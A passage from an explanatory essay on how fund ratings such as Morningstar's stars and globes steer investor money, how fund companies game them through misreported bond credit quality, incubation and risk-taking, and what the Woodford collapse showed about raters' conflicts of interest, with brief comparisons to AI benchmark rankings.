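Reuter and Zitzewitz also found that the typical five-star fund grew by 41 percentage points more over two years than the typical one-star fund, and that about nine of those points came from the stars themselves. The rest reflected returns, fees, marketing and other differences that investors could respond to directly. Phillips was therefore right about most of the correlation, but not all of it. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) estimate that a fifth star is still worth about 6% of assets over two years, and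 Ben-David and colleagues, using a different method, got 6% to 7% for a change of one star.

Advertising is harder to rule out than returns as an explanation for the flows. The cutoff comparison answers one version of the objection, that heavily marketed funds tend to have more stars, because there is no particular reason for a fund at the 90th percentile to have had a bigger marketing budget than one at the 89th. But once a fund has its fifth star, its owner may advertise the rating, and neither this comparison nor the 2002 reform can separate investors who look up the stars from those who see them in an advertisement. Del Guercio and Tkac saw flows respond immediately, probably too soon for a new campaign to account for all of the response. For a fund company deciding how much a star is worth, it hardly matters which way investors learned of the rating.

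Morningstar now makes the opposite case from Phillips. It calls rating changes "catalysts that actively direct investor capital" on a web page that sells licences to advertise its ratings. Its study of US funds from 2011 to 2025 found that funds grew by around 40% in the two years after a star upgrade and shrank by 2% after a downgrade. Those figures include the effect of the returns that led to the rating changes, so they overstate the effect of the ratings themselves.

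### Stars against the textbook

Investors may do their own careful analysis and happen to agree with Morningstar. Under the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in finance, an investor credits a manager only for returns beyond what the fund's exposure to the overall market would have produced. Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?*, had found that fund investors account for market risk in roughly this way. The result was surprising because few households could do the calculation.

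Ben-David and colleagues tested how often different signals matched the direction of a fund's flows. Guessing would be right half the time. The textbook model was right 60.6% of the time, and a rule that money flows into five-star funds and out of the others was right 67.9% of the time. Between 1997 and 2011, five-star funds took in $656 billion. An equal number of funds chosen by plain returns or by any of three standard risk models took in $274 billion to $326 billion, depending on the measure.

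They also explained why the earlier study might have gone wrong. When they ran the same test on simulated investors who ignored risk entirely, those investors appeared to allow for market risk almost as much as real ones did. Differences in funds' market exposure affect returns most in months when the market soars or plunges, and in those months investors respond least to performance of any kind. A test that pools all the months can therefore make investors appear to allow for market risk even when they ignore it.

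A better match doesn't prove that the stars caused the flows. *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (2022), the published version of the paper, concludes more broadly that simple performance chasing explains flows best. The stars are one convenient way to chase performance. The months before the reform offer a more direct test of whether investors considered more than the stars. Morningstar had announced the new method by April 2002, and anyone who cared about style could already have compared funds with their peers, but from March to May flows still tracked the old stars.

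Investors may still have been rational. *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* presents a model in which a fund's reputation moves in jumps, so rational investors send it more money after an upgrade even though the stars contain no new information. In that model, expected performance also jumps, but Reuter and Zitzewitz found no significant difference in later returns between funds just above a cutoff and funds just below it.

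### Better than which other funds?

In June 2002, Morningstar changed which funds it compared each fund against, without changing its opinion of any manager. The gap in monthly flows between the most and least popular styles fell from 3.3% of assets to 1.4%. Investors who bought highly rated funds in the 1990s had been betting on whichever style had recently done best, and most of them probably didn't know it. After the reform, buying highly rated funds spread their money across all nine styles. In both periods, the choice of comparison group shaped where their money went, and the choice of tests in an AI index could similarly shape what its followers buy.

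## How fund companies raise a rating without becoming better

Morningstar chose its comparison groups more carefully after 2002, but a fund company can still manipulate several different things to raise a fund's rating without managing money better.

| What the company manipulates | Example |
|---|---|
| The data it supplies | Reporting risky bonds as safe ones |
| The sample it shows | Starting ten funds and selling only the winners |
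| The comparison group | Naming a benchmark index that suits the fund |
| The product itself | Taking bigger risks in the hope of another star |

The remedies also differ, because a rater can check a number against a filing but can't check a fund it doesn't know exists. The most detailed evidence and the longest argument concern the data that bond funds supply.

### What bond funds told Morningstar

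A bond is a loan to a company or government, and credit agencies grade the chance that the borrower won't repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB count as investment grade. Investors call bonds rated BB or lower "junk", and they pay more interest because they default more often.

Morningstar labels a bond fund's credit quality high, medium or low in its style box, a small grid that also shows how sensitive the fund is to interest rates. The label comes from a survey in which the fund company states what share of the fund's bonds are AAA, AA and so on. The company also files a full list of the fund's holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those lists are public, as Money and Banking's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2019) points out, but tedious to check. The average actively managed stock fund holds roughly 100 positions, and the average bond fund holds more than 600.

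In *Don't Take Their Word for It*, Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021) checked Morningstar's labels for 675 US bond funds between 2003 and mid-2018. They used agency ratings to calculate the percentage of each fund's holdings at each rating level, applied Morningstar's published formula to those percentages, and compared the result with the label Morningstar displayed. They counted a fund as misclassified if Morningstar labeled it high or medium quality but the formula gave its holdings a lower label.

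The paper's headline claim is that up to 31.4% of high- and medium-quality funds were misclassified in 2018. Its yearly counts put the 2018 share a little lower, at 27% (191 of 704 observations, each covering one fund in one quarter). In those counts, the share was never much above 1% before 2010, and it was between 26% and 32% from 2011 on.

Morningstar changed its scoring in August 2010. The old scale gave AAA bonds 2 points, AA bonds 3, and one more point for each lower grade. The new one followed the risk of default, with 0 for AAA, 0.56 for AA, 17.78 for BB and 49.44 for B. Suppose a fund reports 5% of its portfolio as AAA when those bonds are really rated B. On the old scale, this improved its average by a quarter of a grade. On the new scale, it improved the average by about 2.5 points, more than four times the distance between AAA and AA. It is hard to believe that so many managers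 began misreporting at the same moment. Some companies may have responded to the new scale by misreporting, but existing discrepancies would also have begun to matter.

Misclassified funds returned about 0.03 percentage points a month (roughly 0.36 a year) more than funds with the same label in the same category, but no more than funds whose holdings were equally risky. They still had between 0.17 and 0.38 more stars than their peers (the lower figure compares funds with equal three-year returns). Their fees were about 0.08 percentage points a year higher, a difference of 11%. They were also about 12% more likely to take in more money than investors withdrew, and over 20% more likely for the shares sold to individuals and retirement savers.

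Morningstar awards stars for returns within a category, and the style-box label plays no part. According to Chen and colleagues, misclassified funds earned their stars by holding risky bonds, because the formula penalises the risk too lightly. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Apart from the effect of compounding, the penalty is roughly the square of a fund's yearly volatility, so a bond fund whose volatility rose from 3% to 4% would lose only about 0.07 percentage points a year, a fifth of the extra return that misclassified funds earned. The safe label then hid the risk from investors, who, when two funds had the same stars, put more money into the one they believed to be safer.

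### Morningstar's reply

Morningstar responded briefly in November 2019 and at more length in December. It agreed that its own calculations differed from what funds reported, but called the charge of misreporting a "leap in logic" (Merrefield, 2019, *Are 30% of bond funds riskier than they appear?*). It attributed the difference mainly to unrated bonds. A city may have a good credit rating even though no agency has rated the bond that paid for its city hall. A fund manager might report that bond as safe, while Morningstar's formula, which the economists had used, scored unrated bonds as junk.

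In the economists' own paper, the averages for all the funds over the whole period suggest that Morningstar was looking in the right place.

| Share of the portfolio | As funds reported it | As calculated from holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade (AAA to BBB) | 72.2% | 68.2% |
| Rated junk (BB and below) | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| Unrated | 1.7% | 6.5% |

On average, funds reported slightly more bonds rated as junk than they held. The gap is in the unrated bonds, most of which funds seem to have reported in the survey as investment grade. The misclassified funds may differ from this average, but the dispute depends heavily on how risky unrated bonds are.

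Chen and colleagues gave three answers. In one, they dropped every fund that held any unrated bonds, and their results held. But over 90% of their observations include some unrated bonds, so the test relies on a small and possibly unusual remainder, which makes it less decisive. In another, they compared yields on corporate bonds issued between 2010 and 2016 with maturities of six to ten years. Unrated bonds yielded 7.1% on average, close to the 7.7% on junk bonds and far above the 3.75% on bonds rated BBB or A.

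The paper's best evidence of misclassification is that the funds' returns moved with junk bonds. Misclassified funds fell behind others with the same label in months when a large junk-bond fund lost more than 1%, and pulled ahead when it gained more than 1%. The differences were small, at 0.05 and 0.08 percentage points, but funds that held what their labels implied should not have moved with junk bonds at all.

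None of this proves intent, though some of the evidence suggests it. Merrefield reports that in the first version of the study, 99% of the misstatements made a fund look safer. Random errors would have gone in both directions, but consistently treating unrated bonds as safe would also have skewed the errors one way. Which company ran a fund explained more than a fifth of the variation in whether the fund was misclassified. That could reflect a company's policy of flattering its funds, or just one back office filling in all its surveys the same way. The economists also found that misclassification tended to start after poor returns, but that result was only weakly significant.

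Morningstar also objected that the economists had confused the style box with the category. Jeffrey Ptak, its chief ratings officer, said in PLANADVISER's *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?* that someone might succeed in gaming the style box without affecting the fund's category. Morningstar had asked for a list of funds in the wrong categories, and the economists could not supply one because they had defined misclassification by the style box. They replied that their findings held within categories, and the published tests do compare funds in the same category.

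The objection counts against the idea that false reports moved funds into categories where stars were easier to earn, but not against the finding that, within a category, funds that were riskier than their labels implied got more stars and more money. The two systems are also not entirely separate. Morningstar (2021) notes that category assignments may use a fund's credit breakdown, though never the style box itself.

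The *Journal of Finance* published the study in August 2021, and a month later PLANADVISER still called the argument a stalemate. Morningstar's fixed-income data director said the company had no clear idea what data or method the economists had used. Yet Morningstar wrote in its second response, which Chen and colleagues quote, that it could "largely reproduce" their main analysis. One financial adviser complained that the paper gave no examples of misclassified funds. On the evidence so far, many funds were probably riskier than their labels indicated, but nobody has shown how many companies meant to mislead.

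### Opening the winners and closing the rest

A company can also mislead investors with accurate figures. In fund incubation, it starts several funds privately and watches how they perform. Gibson and Finke (2014) explain that the company registers such a fund with the Securities and Exchange Commission at the start but does not market its performance until the results are known. It then sells the successful funds to the public along with their track records, and often closes the others without publicity.

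*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5%, after adjusting for risk. Once they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds but no longer outperformed them. The data ran from 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds, according to Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. One firm incubated about a dozen funds, and one of them returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance after opening to the public was mediocre.

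Luck alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a company starts ten funds with equally ordinary managers, and their returns differ only by luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one fund's luck is below z standard deviations. If the funds' luck is independent, the chance that all ten are below z is Φ(z)¹⁰. This equals one-half when Φ(z) is 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, which corresponds to a z of about 1.5. The best fund's median return is therefore about 7.5 percentage points above the return expected of all ten.

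The average lead is slightly higher, because an occasional huge winner pulls it up:

expected best of ten = ∫ z × 10 × φ(z) × Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and the integral runs over all values of z. Multiplying 1.54 by 5 gives 7.7 points, all due to luck. The same calculation for other numbers of funds shows how quickly the bias grows.

| Funds started | Expected luck of the best fund, in points |
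|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few funds, so even a small company can do this. A longer trial reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. If the spread over one year is 5 points, the spread in the average yearly return over three years is 5 ÷ √3, or 2.9 points. The best of ten unskilled funds would still lead by 4.4 points a year, and the best of five by 3.4, which is close to the advantage that Evans measured.

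Real managers may differ in skill, and if they do, picking the winner does find a slightly better fund. If skill also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten funds could be expected to beat the average fund by 8.3 points, of which only 1.1 would be skill. An investor would be right to prefer that fund but would greatly overestimate how much better it was. The same arithmetic applies to private variants of an AI model if the developer publishes only the best score.

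The bias also grows with the spread, so companies benefit from incubating volatile funds. Doubling the spread to 10 points doubles the winner's expected luck to 15.4 points. Companies do seem to choose on raw returns. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that incubated funds with higher total returns were more likely to open to the public, but that risk-adjusted returns made no difference.

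Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, also found that the average incubated fund beat others by up to 3.41% a year, but that many of the funds companies opened had done badly in private. These tended to have lower relative risk and to be of types that attract large inflows. Companies apparently sometimes open a fund because they expect its type to sell, whatever its record. A company could therefore gain the 7.7 points by opening only its best fund of ten, but luck adds less than that to the typical incubated fund's record.

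### Convenient benchmarks and bigger bets

In their prospectus, the legal document for investors, funds usually compare themselves with an index they choose. Sensoy (2009), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, found that some US stock funds named an index that did not match the size of the companies they held, or their leaning toward value or growth shares. Suppose a fund buys shares in small companies and names an index of large ones. If small companies return 11% and large ones 8%, an average manager can advertise a lead of three percentage points. When large companies do better, the mismatch will make the fund look bad, but the fund company can then emphasise something else in its advertising.

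Morningstar's stars are largely safe from this trick because Morningstar, not the fund, picks the category. Merrefield reports that Ptak described the category as a time-lapse picture, typically covering 36 months, and the style box as a snapshot. Because the category covers such a long period, a fund can't change it by rearranging its holdings for a week, but a fund that really does change style can be compared with its former peers for a long time. It is unclear whether drifting improves performance, since some studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that stock funds did better when they strayed from their stated objective, and others found that consistent funds did better.

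A company can also change the fund itself by taking more risk, because inflows jump when a fund crosses a star cutoff. For example, a four-star fund might need to beat its expected return by two points to earn a fifth star. If its returns have a standard deviation of two points, it has a 16% chance. If the manager makes bigger bets and doubles the standard deviation to four points, the chance rises to 31%, with no improvement in the expected return. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that a fifth star brings in new money equal to about 6% of assets, so the bigger bets raise the expected inflow from 1.0% of assets to 1.9%.

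The same bet makes a drop to three stars more likely, but investor flows respond most to the cutoff between four and five stars, so the company may lose less from a bad result than it gains from a good one. A fund comfortably inside the top tenth has reason to play safe instead. Young funds have the most reason to gamble, since a single good year makes up a third of a three-year record but only a tenth of a ten-year one. These are inferences from incentives, and managers may hold back for fear of losing their jobs. But in the bond study, funds that took more credit risk did earn more stars.

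When a fund company gambles for a star, the rating changes what the company makes, but investors are no better off. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that ratings will improve products. Some changes also don't last. In green window dressing, for example, a fund holds cleaner companies only around the date it reports its holdings.

### What filings and rule changes have curbed

Public filings let the economists find the discrepancy in bond funds, but did not by themselves end it. The yearly audit of a fund's accounts doesn't cover a survey that the company sends to a rater. In April 2019, before the study appeared, Morningstar announced in its *Fixed-Income Style Box Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that it would start calculating the style box from funds' actual holdings, because it had never been able to make sure that all companies followed the same standards in the survey. A year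 later, Chen and colleagues found Morningstar still using the survey, and in 2021 Morningstar said it would keep the self-reported credit data "to promote continuity".

Morningstar changed its scoring method in February 2022 (Morningstar, 2022). Under the new method, a AAA bond scores 1, a B-rated bond 15 and the lowest grade 21, on a scale of 27 fairly even steps. Reporting 5% of a portfolio as AAA when it is B now improves the average by 0.7 of a step, so a small misstatement seldom changes the label. Fund companies may not use their own ratings in the survey, and must report as unrated any bond that no agency has rated. If more than 10% of the portfolio is unrated, the fund gets no style box. Morningstar expected this rule to take the style box away from about a tenth of the portfolios that had one.

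The formula now ignores unrated bonds if they make up less than 10% of a fund. This is fairer to a fund that owns the city-hall bond, and it removes the main reason to disguise such holdings. But a fund can also stay under the limit with unrated bonds that behave like junk bonds, report them truthfully, and keep the same label.

Incubation is easier to correct for than to prevent. Evans found that the bias disappears if a rater excludes either a fund's earliest years or any returns from before the fund had a ticker symbol, the short code investors use to look it up. Screening out small funds does not remove the bias. A rater could apply either of the effective filters using dates it can check. It would then be grading only returns earned after the company chose which funds to keep, so it would not need to know how many sister funds the company had closed.

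Of the four kinds of gaming, raters have done best against convenient comparison groups, by choosing the groups themselves. Taking bigger bets is the hardest kind to stop, because the company reports everything truthfully and the fund is in the right category. The remaining defence is to change the formula, which Morningstar could do by raising its risk-aversion parameter. But even going from 2 to 8 would increase the penalty in the earlier bond example from 0.07 points a year to about 0.28, which is less than the 0.36 points that misclassified funds gained from their riskier holdings. A penalty that heavy would also lower the ratings of funds whose investors knew about the risk and wanted it.

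## The Woodford fund and raters who earn money from what they recommend

Neil Woodford published his fund's holdings every month, and anyone who read the lists could see the fund filling up with shares that were hard to sell. Hargreaves Lansdown, Britain's largest website for buying funds, still recommended it until the day in June 2019 when investors lost access to their money. Hargreaves earned fees on the money its clients kept in the fund. Those fees are an obvious reason to distrust the recommendation, but they explain less of what happened than they seem to.

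### A star manager and a frozen fund

Woodford had spent 25 years at the fund company Invesco Perpetual, where his funds held Gold ratings, according to Morningstar's *Woodford's Former Funds Downgraded*. In 2014 he left and opened the Woodford Equity Income Fund. According to the *Decision Notice* (2025) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, the fund held nearly £1.7 billion within weeks and £10.1 billion by May 2017. Until then it had generally beaten the British stock market.

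In April 2017, Woodford turned from large global companies to smaller British ones, which he thought had become too cheap after the Brexit vote. The fund fell behind the market, and investors began to leave. They were entitled to repayment within four business days, but shares in small companies trade in low volumes, and some of the fund's holdings weren't traded on a stock exchange at all. As investors left, Woodford's firm mostly sold the holdings that were easy to sell. The FCA estimated that the proportion of the fund that could be sold within seven days fell from 18% in July 2018 to 8% in June 2019. All 221 similar funds that the FCA checked could have sold a larger proportion.

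The fund's limits should have prevented this. British rules allowed it to hold no more than 10% in unquoted shares. But four of its unquoted companies obtained listings on a small exchange in Guernsey, so their shares stopped counting toward the 10%, though they were no easier to sell. In September 2018, Woodford's firm stopped applying one of its own liquidity limits, which the fund was about to breach continuously. As with the bond funds' credit labels, the reported number made the portfolio look safer than it was.

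On 31 May 2019, Kent County Council asked for its £237 million back. Link Fund Solutions, the company legally responsible for the fund, suspended all withdrawals from 3 June and decided that October to wind the fund up. The fund was worth about £3.6 billion when withdrawals were suspended, and by July 2025 the liquidators had returned £2.56 billion, or roughly 71%. At that rate, the average Hargreaves client who held the fund directly, with £8,152 in it, would have got back about £5,800. The FCA secured a £230 million redress scheme from Link, which makes up part of the difference. The law firm CMS reports that the FCA would otherwise have proposed fining Link £50 million.

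In 2025 the FCA decided to fine Woodford £5.9 million and his firm £40 million, and to ban him from managing funds for ordinary investors. Both took the decisions to a tribunal, so the findings are provisional until it rules. According to The Guardian, the firm strongly disagrees with the findings and blames the liquidity framework that Link imposed. The newspaper also reported in August 2025 that thousands of investors were suing Hargreaves. In June 2026 the FCA opened a separate civil case over Woodford's new venture, W4.0. It accuses Woodford and W4.0 of giving investment advice without authorisation, according to International Adviser's *UK regulator seeking injunction against Neil Woodford and UAE-based firm*. W4.0 rejects the FCA's account (Grice, 2026, *'We do not accept the FCA's characterisation'*).

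### What Hargreaves knew and what it earned

Hargreaves had published a list of favourite funds since 2003. It added Woodford's new fund at launch because of his record at Invesco, and kept it when it cut the list from about 150 funds to 50 in January 2019. Hargreaves Lansdown (2019) told a parliamentary committee that its analysts had noticed the growth in the fund's small and unquoted holdings in November 2017 and urged Woodford to deal with it. Woodford promised to buy no more unquoted companies. That December, Hargreaves told its clients about the growing share of such holdings, but it kept recommending the fund because Woodford had recovered from bad spells before.

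Hargreaves Lansdown's staff met or phoned Woodford's team 31 times after the fund joined the list, but still missed important facts. The fund broke the 10% limit on unquoted stocks in February and March 2018, and Hargreaves learned of it only after the suspension. Woodford's firm replied that it had to report only breaches that lasted to the end of a month, according to City AM's *Woodford failed to warn Hargreaves Lansdown of unquoted stocks breach*.

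Hargreaves's platform fees gave it a reason to keep people investing, but little reason to prefer Woodford's fund. It charged the same rate whichever fund a client held, so if it had dropped Woodford's and clients had moved their money to another fund on the site, its platform fees would have been much the same. It collected about £41 million in platform fees on the fund between 2014 and April 2019, which never made up more than 3% of its revenue in any year. Fund companies had once paid British platforms a commission, but a ban on this for new business took effect in April 2014, shortly before Woodford's fund opened, and Hargreaves said it passed on to clients any commission it still received.

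It had other ties to the fund. Its own multi-manager funds, which invest in other companies' funds, held Woodford's. It had also negotiated a discount for its clients, who by 2019 paid Woodford 0.5% a year instead of the standard 0.75%. It used such discounts to promote the list.

Its clients' existing holdings probably mattered more by the end. Portfolio Adviser put them at about a quarter of the fund, or £1.1 billion. At the suspension, the fund could have sold only about £290 million of its assets within a week. If Hargreaves clients had withdrawn roughly a quarter of their money at once, the fund would have had to sell all of those assets, and the clients who stayed would have owned what was left. Hargreaves told the committee that it had welcomed Woodford's promise in May 2019 to sell his unquoted holdings partly because the announcement might slow withdrawals. A rater in that position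 can hardly publish a warning without setting off the run it is warning about. A warning would have done less damage in November 2017, when the fund was much larger and its assets were easier to sell.

### What other raters said, and when

Morningstar's *Woodford Woes Raise Questions Over Hargreaves' Best Buy List* reported that two competing platforms, AJ Bell and Charles Stanley, had dropped the fund more than a year before the suspension.

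| When | Rater | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| More than a year before the suspension | AJ Bell and Charles Stanley | Removed the fund from their lists |
| About a year before | Morningstar | Cut its rating from Silver to Bronze |
| April 2019 | Square Mile, a research firm | Suspended its rating |
| 20 May 2019 | Morningstar | Cut its rating to Neutral |
| 3 June 2019 | Hargreaves Lansdown | Removed the fund, after the suspension |
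| 5 June 2019 | Morningstar | Cut its rating to Negative |

AJ Bell and Charles Stanley are platforms too, so being a platform did not by itself make a rater slow. Morningstar had no such platform to protect, but its lowest grade still came two days too late. Its analyst Peter Brunt had already called the portfolio probably the most illiquid that Morningstar covered, in *Why Morningstar Downgraded Woodford Equity Income* (Black, 2019). He explained that a Negative rating would have meant the fund was sure to underperform, and he thought some of the shares it held might still recover. The rating forecast returns, but the immediate danger was that investors wouldn't be able to withdraw their money. Investors who looked only at the "Neutral" grade in May missed the clear warning in Morningstar's analysis.

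### What commissions did to best-buy lists

One fund can't show how much payments influence recommendations in general. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data that the FCA had collected from three large British platforms for 2006 to 2015. Each platform offered about 1,600 funds on average and recommended 7% of them. The data included the share of its fees that each fund secretly passed to the platform, and which funds belonged to the platform's own group. The paper estimated how likely a platform was to add a fund to its recommendations or remove one, given the fund's past returns, costs, size and Morningstar ratings.

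In a given month, platforms were about three times as likely to add one of their own funds to their recommendation lists as an otherwise identical outside fund. They were also less likely to remove their own funds. In the long run, these two differences would put 14.6% of own-brand funds on the lists, compared with 3.9% of the others. Commission had a smaller effect. If a fund raised its commission by 0.42% of the money invested, its long-run chance of being on a list rose from 4.2% to 6.4%.

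Own-brand funds and those that paid more commission might have been better in ways the data did not capture. To check, the economists ran the same test on Morningstar's analyst ratings and found that neither ownership nor commission made a significant difference. This doesn't prove that Morningstar's analysts were right about the funds, but they were doing much the same job without the same incentives, and they didn't favour these funds.

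The lists were still useful. Recommended funds beat their benchmarks by 0.08% a year after costs, while the other funds on the platforms trailed theirs by 0.86%. But six in ten recommendations were for funds that also had a Morningstar medal. Before the commission ban, funds that only the platforms recommended did no better than funds they left out, while funds that only Morningstar recommended did better. In a 2017 version of the study, Cookson and colleagues also found that listed funds paying more commission did not perform worse than other listed funds. The platforms seem to have used commission to choose among reasonable funds, without recommending terrible ones.

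After the ban, the platforms' independent choices began to outperform, and the yearly cost to new investors fell by 0.33 percentage points, or £33 on £10,000. But the platforms favoured their own funds more strongly than before. The economists suggest that platforms had less reason to recommend outside funds once those funds stopped paying them. Banning one kind of payment can therefore leave a rater more influenced by its other interests.

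Reuter and Zitzewitz had found something similar in the press. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) compared fund recommendations in three personal finance magazines and two national newspapers with the fund companies' earlier ad spending. Companies that had advertised more in a magazine got more recommendations from it, but the newspapers showed no such pattern. Readers lost little from the bias because the magazine editors weren't good at picking winners in the first place. The funds they would probably have picked without the bias went on to earn similar returns.

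Raters can forecast badly even when they take no money from sellers. Investment consultants advise pension funds and other large institutions, which usually pay their fees. *Picking Winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2016) examined consultants' recommendations of US stock funds and found no evidence that they added value. Investors moved a great deal of money in response to these recommendations, which were based largely on qualitative judgements about the managers rather than past returns.

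### S&P's grades before and after 1974

Credit ratings allow a cleaner test of whether grades depend on who pays, because two agencies often grade the same bond. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's grades with Moody's grades for the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower grades than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

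A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' grades, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed. If S&P had decided around then that it had been too strict in general, its grades should have risen for all kinds of bonds. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P was more generous only where it had more to gain, on bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. The evidence still comes from one agency making one switch, and the comparison alone can't show whether S&P's old grades were too harsh or its new ones too generous. But who paid S&P probably affected its grades, even with a competitor grading the same bonds. That should worry anyone who relies on a rater, such as Arena, that has paying customers among the firms it rates.

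### Does reputation keep raters honest?

Raters can reasonably reply that their grades are worth paying for only as long as investors believe them, so no single fee should be worth losing that trust. Charging only users might not raise enough to do the work, because users can often learn a grade for free. PPI, a Washington think tank, concludes that charging issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often.

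That is a fair point about the order of the grades, but critics usually object to their level. An agency that rated every security two steps too high could still rank them perfectly, but it would mislead an investor who needed a safe one. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that there is ample evidence of agencies inflating grades to win business, but doubts that removing issuers' fees would be enough to make ratings accurate.

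The British platforms provide a more direct test, since customers could see one of their conflicts and not the other. When a platform recommended its own funds, investors discounted the recommendations so heavily that they brought in almost no extra money. Investors did not discount recommendations of funds that paid high commissions, because they had no way of knowing which ones did. So users can punish a bias they can see. But the platforms kept favouring their own funds, which suggests the punishment was too mild to stop them.

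Hargreaves's shares started the week of the suspension at £22.52 and soon fell below £20, a loss of more than a tenth, which one analyst attributed partly to damage to its reputation. But this loss came five years after Hargreaves first recommended the fund and about eighteen months after it became worried. Until the suspension, concern for its reputation may have encouraged it to wait, because dropping a manager it had championed for so long would have meant admitting a mistake when the fund might still recover.

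The claim that users won't pay is only partly right. After the commission ban, British investors paid platforms directly instead of through the funds' fees, and spent less in total. But they were paying for a place to buy and hold funds, and the recommendations were included. The ban therefore doesn't show that many people would pay for ratings alone. Proposals to have someone other than developers hire AI evaluators face the same problem.

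### Biased grades and late withdrawals

A rater can be too generous when it first gives a grade, or too slow to withdraw it. S&P's switch is evidence about generosity. Woodford's fund looks more like an example of raters being too slow, since it was among the best performers in its sector for its first two and a half years, and many raters that didn't earn fees as Hargreaves did had also liked it.

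The data on best-buy lists make it possible to estimate the two separately. If a platform adds an unlisted fund with probability a each month and removes a listed one with probability d, the share of such funds on the list settles at:

long-run share = a ÷ (a + d)

For own-brand funds, the addition rate a was 0.31% and the removal rate d was 1.81%, which gives a 14.6% share of those funds on the lists. For outside funds, the rates were 0.11% and 2.70%, which gives 3.9%. If the platforms had favoured their own funds only when adding them, and removed them as readily as outside funds, the share of own-brand funds that were on the lists would have been 10.3%. If they had favoured their own funds only when removing them, it would have been 5.7%. Over the full ten years, most of the favouritism therefore came from what the platforms chose to add.

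The difference in removals over the ten years could have been chance, but after the commission ban the platforms were clearly less likely to remove their own funds, by 2.9 percentage points a month. Commission made platforms more likely to add a fund but had no discernible effect on whether they removed it. A ban on payments from rated firms may therefore improve first grades a good deal without making raters withdraw them any sooner.

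Charging users could even make raters slower to withdraw a recommendation, because users who already own something don't want to hear that it is bad. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants acting as investor-paid raters leaned toward grades that suited their client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise them. Clients paid Hargreaves, and nearly 300,000 of them had money in Woodford's fund, directly or through other funds.

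Platforms routinely remove funds from their lists. Britain's five largest platforms dropped 26 funds during 2025, often after a change of manager or a long run of poor returns, according to Anelli (2026), in *The 24 funds removed by the UK's top best-buy lists in 2025*. Dropping a fund is much harder when the rater's followers hold so much of it that they can't all withdraw their money. Shaun Port, chief investment officer of the rival firm Nutmeg, told Portfolio Adviser that Hargreaves should have capped its clients' share of the fund. With a cap, Hargreaves would have had to stop sending money to Woodford while the fund was still popular, but it could have withdrawn its recommendation later without trapping its clients.

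## Morningstar's sustainability globes as a test of steering by rating

Morningstar's globes grade funds on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) standing, whereas everyone who rated Woodford's fund was trying to judge what it would earn. Morningstar launched the globes on 1 March 2016 for more than 20,000 funds and promised that they would help investors "put their money where their values are".

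To have its intended effect, a star rating only has to change what a fund manager does. A globe rating also has to change what companies do, because a fund owns shares in companies but doesn't run them. The company scores used to calculate the globes must also be meaningful measures of sustainability.

### From company scores to globes

Morningstar takes its company scores from Sustainalytics, a research firm it has owned outright since 2020. When the globes launched, Sustainalytics compared each company with others in its industry, then deducted up to 20 points for scandals. Morningstar averaged the scores across a fund's holdings, weighted by size, and ranked the fund within its category. It awarded globes in the same proportions as stars, so the top 10% got five and the bottom 10% got one. It rated a fund only if at least half of the portfolio had scores.

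Most US companies in 2016 and 2017 scored between about 35 and 57, so moving 5% of a fund from a company at the bottom of that range to one at the top would raise the fund's score by 1.1 points. Because Sustainalytics compared companies within industries, a well-run oil producer could outscore a mediocre software firm, and an energy fund could earn five globes by owning the better oil producers.

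Morningstar has revised the method at least twice. In November 2018 it began counting a fund's past scores as well as its current one, which made a sudden change of holdings less rewarding, and it started ranking funds in broader groups. In November 2019 it limited funds with poor absolute scores, such as many energy funds, to three globes, and it required a fund to clear a cutoff by 1% before its rating changed. It also switched to a different Sustainalytics score, which estimates how much of a company's value is at risk from ESG problems it has not dealt with. This score is useful to shareholders, but it can miss a lot of harm that costs them nothing.

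### Company raters that disagree

Sustainalytics is one of several firms that score companies this way, and these firms often score the same company differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of them and found that the correlation between any two firms' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9. If company scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that only about a third of the companies in one firm's top tenth are also in another's.

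The economists sorted the raters' roughly 700 indicators into 64 common topics, which let them split the disagreement into three parts. Scope is which topics a rater covers, measurement is how it scores a company on each topic, and weight is how much each topic counts.

| Topic | Rater A's score (weight) | Rater B's score (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 80 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Labour practices | 60 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
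| Lobbying | Not covered | 20 (20%) |
| Overall | 70 | 42 |

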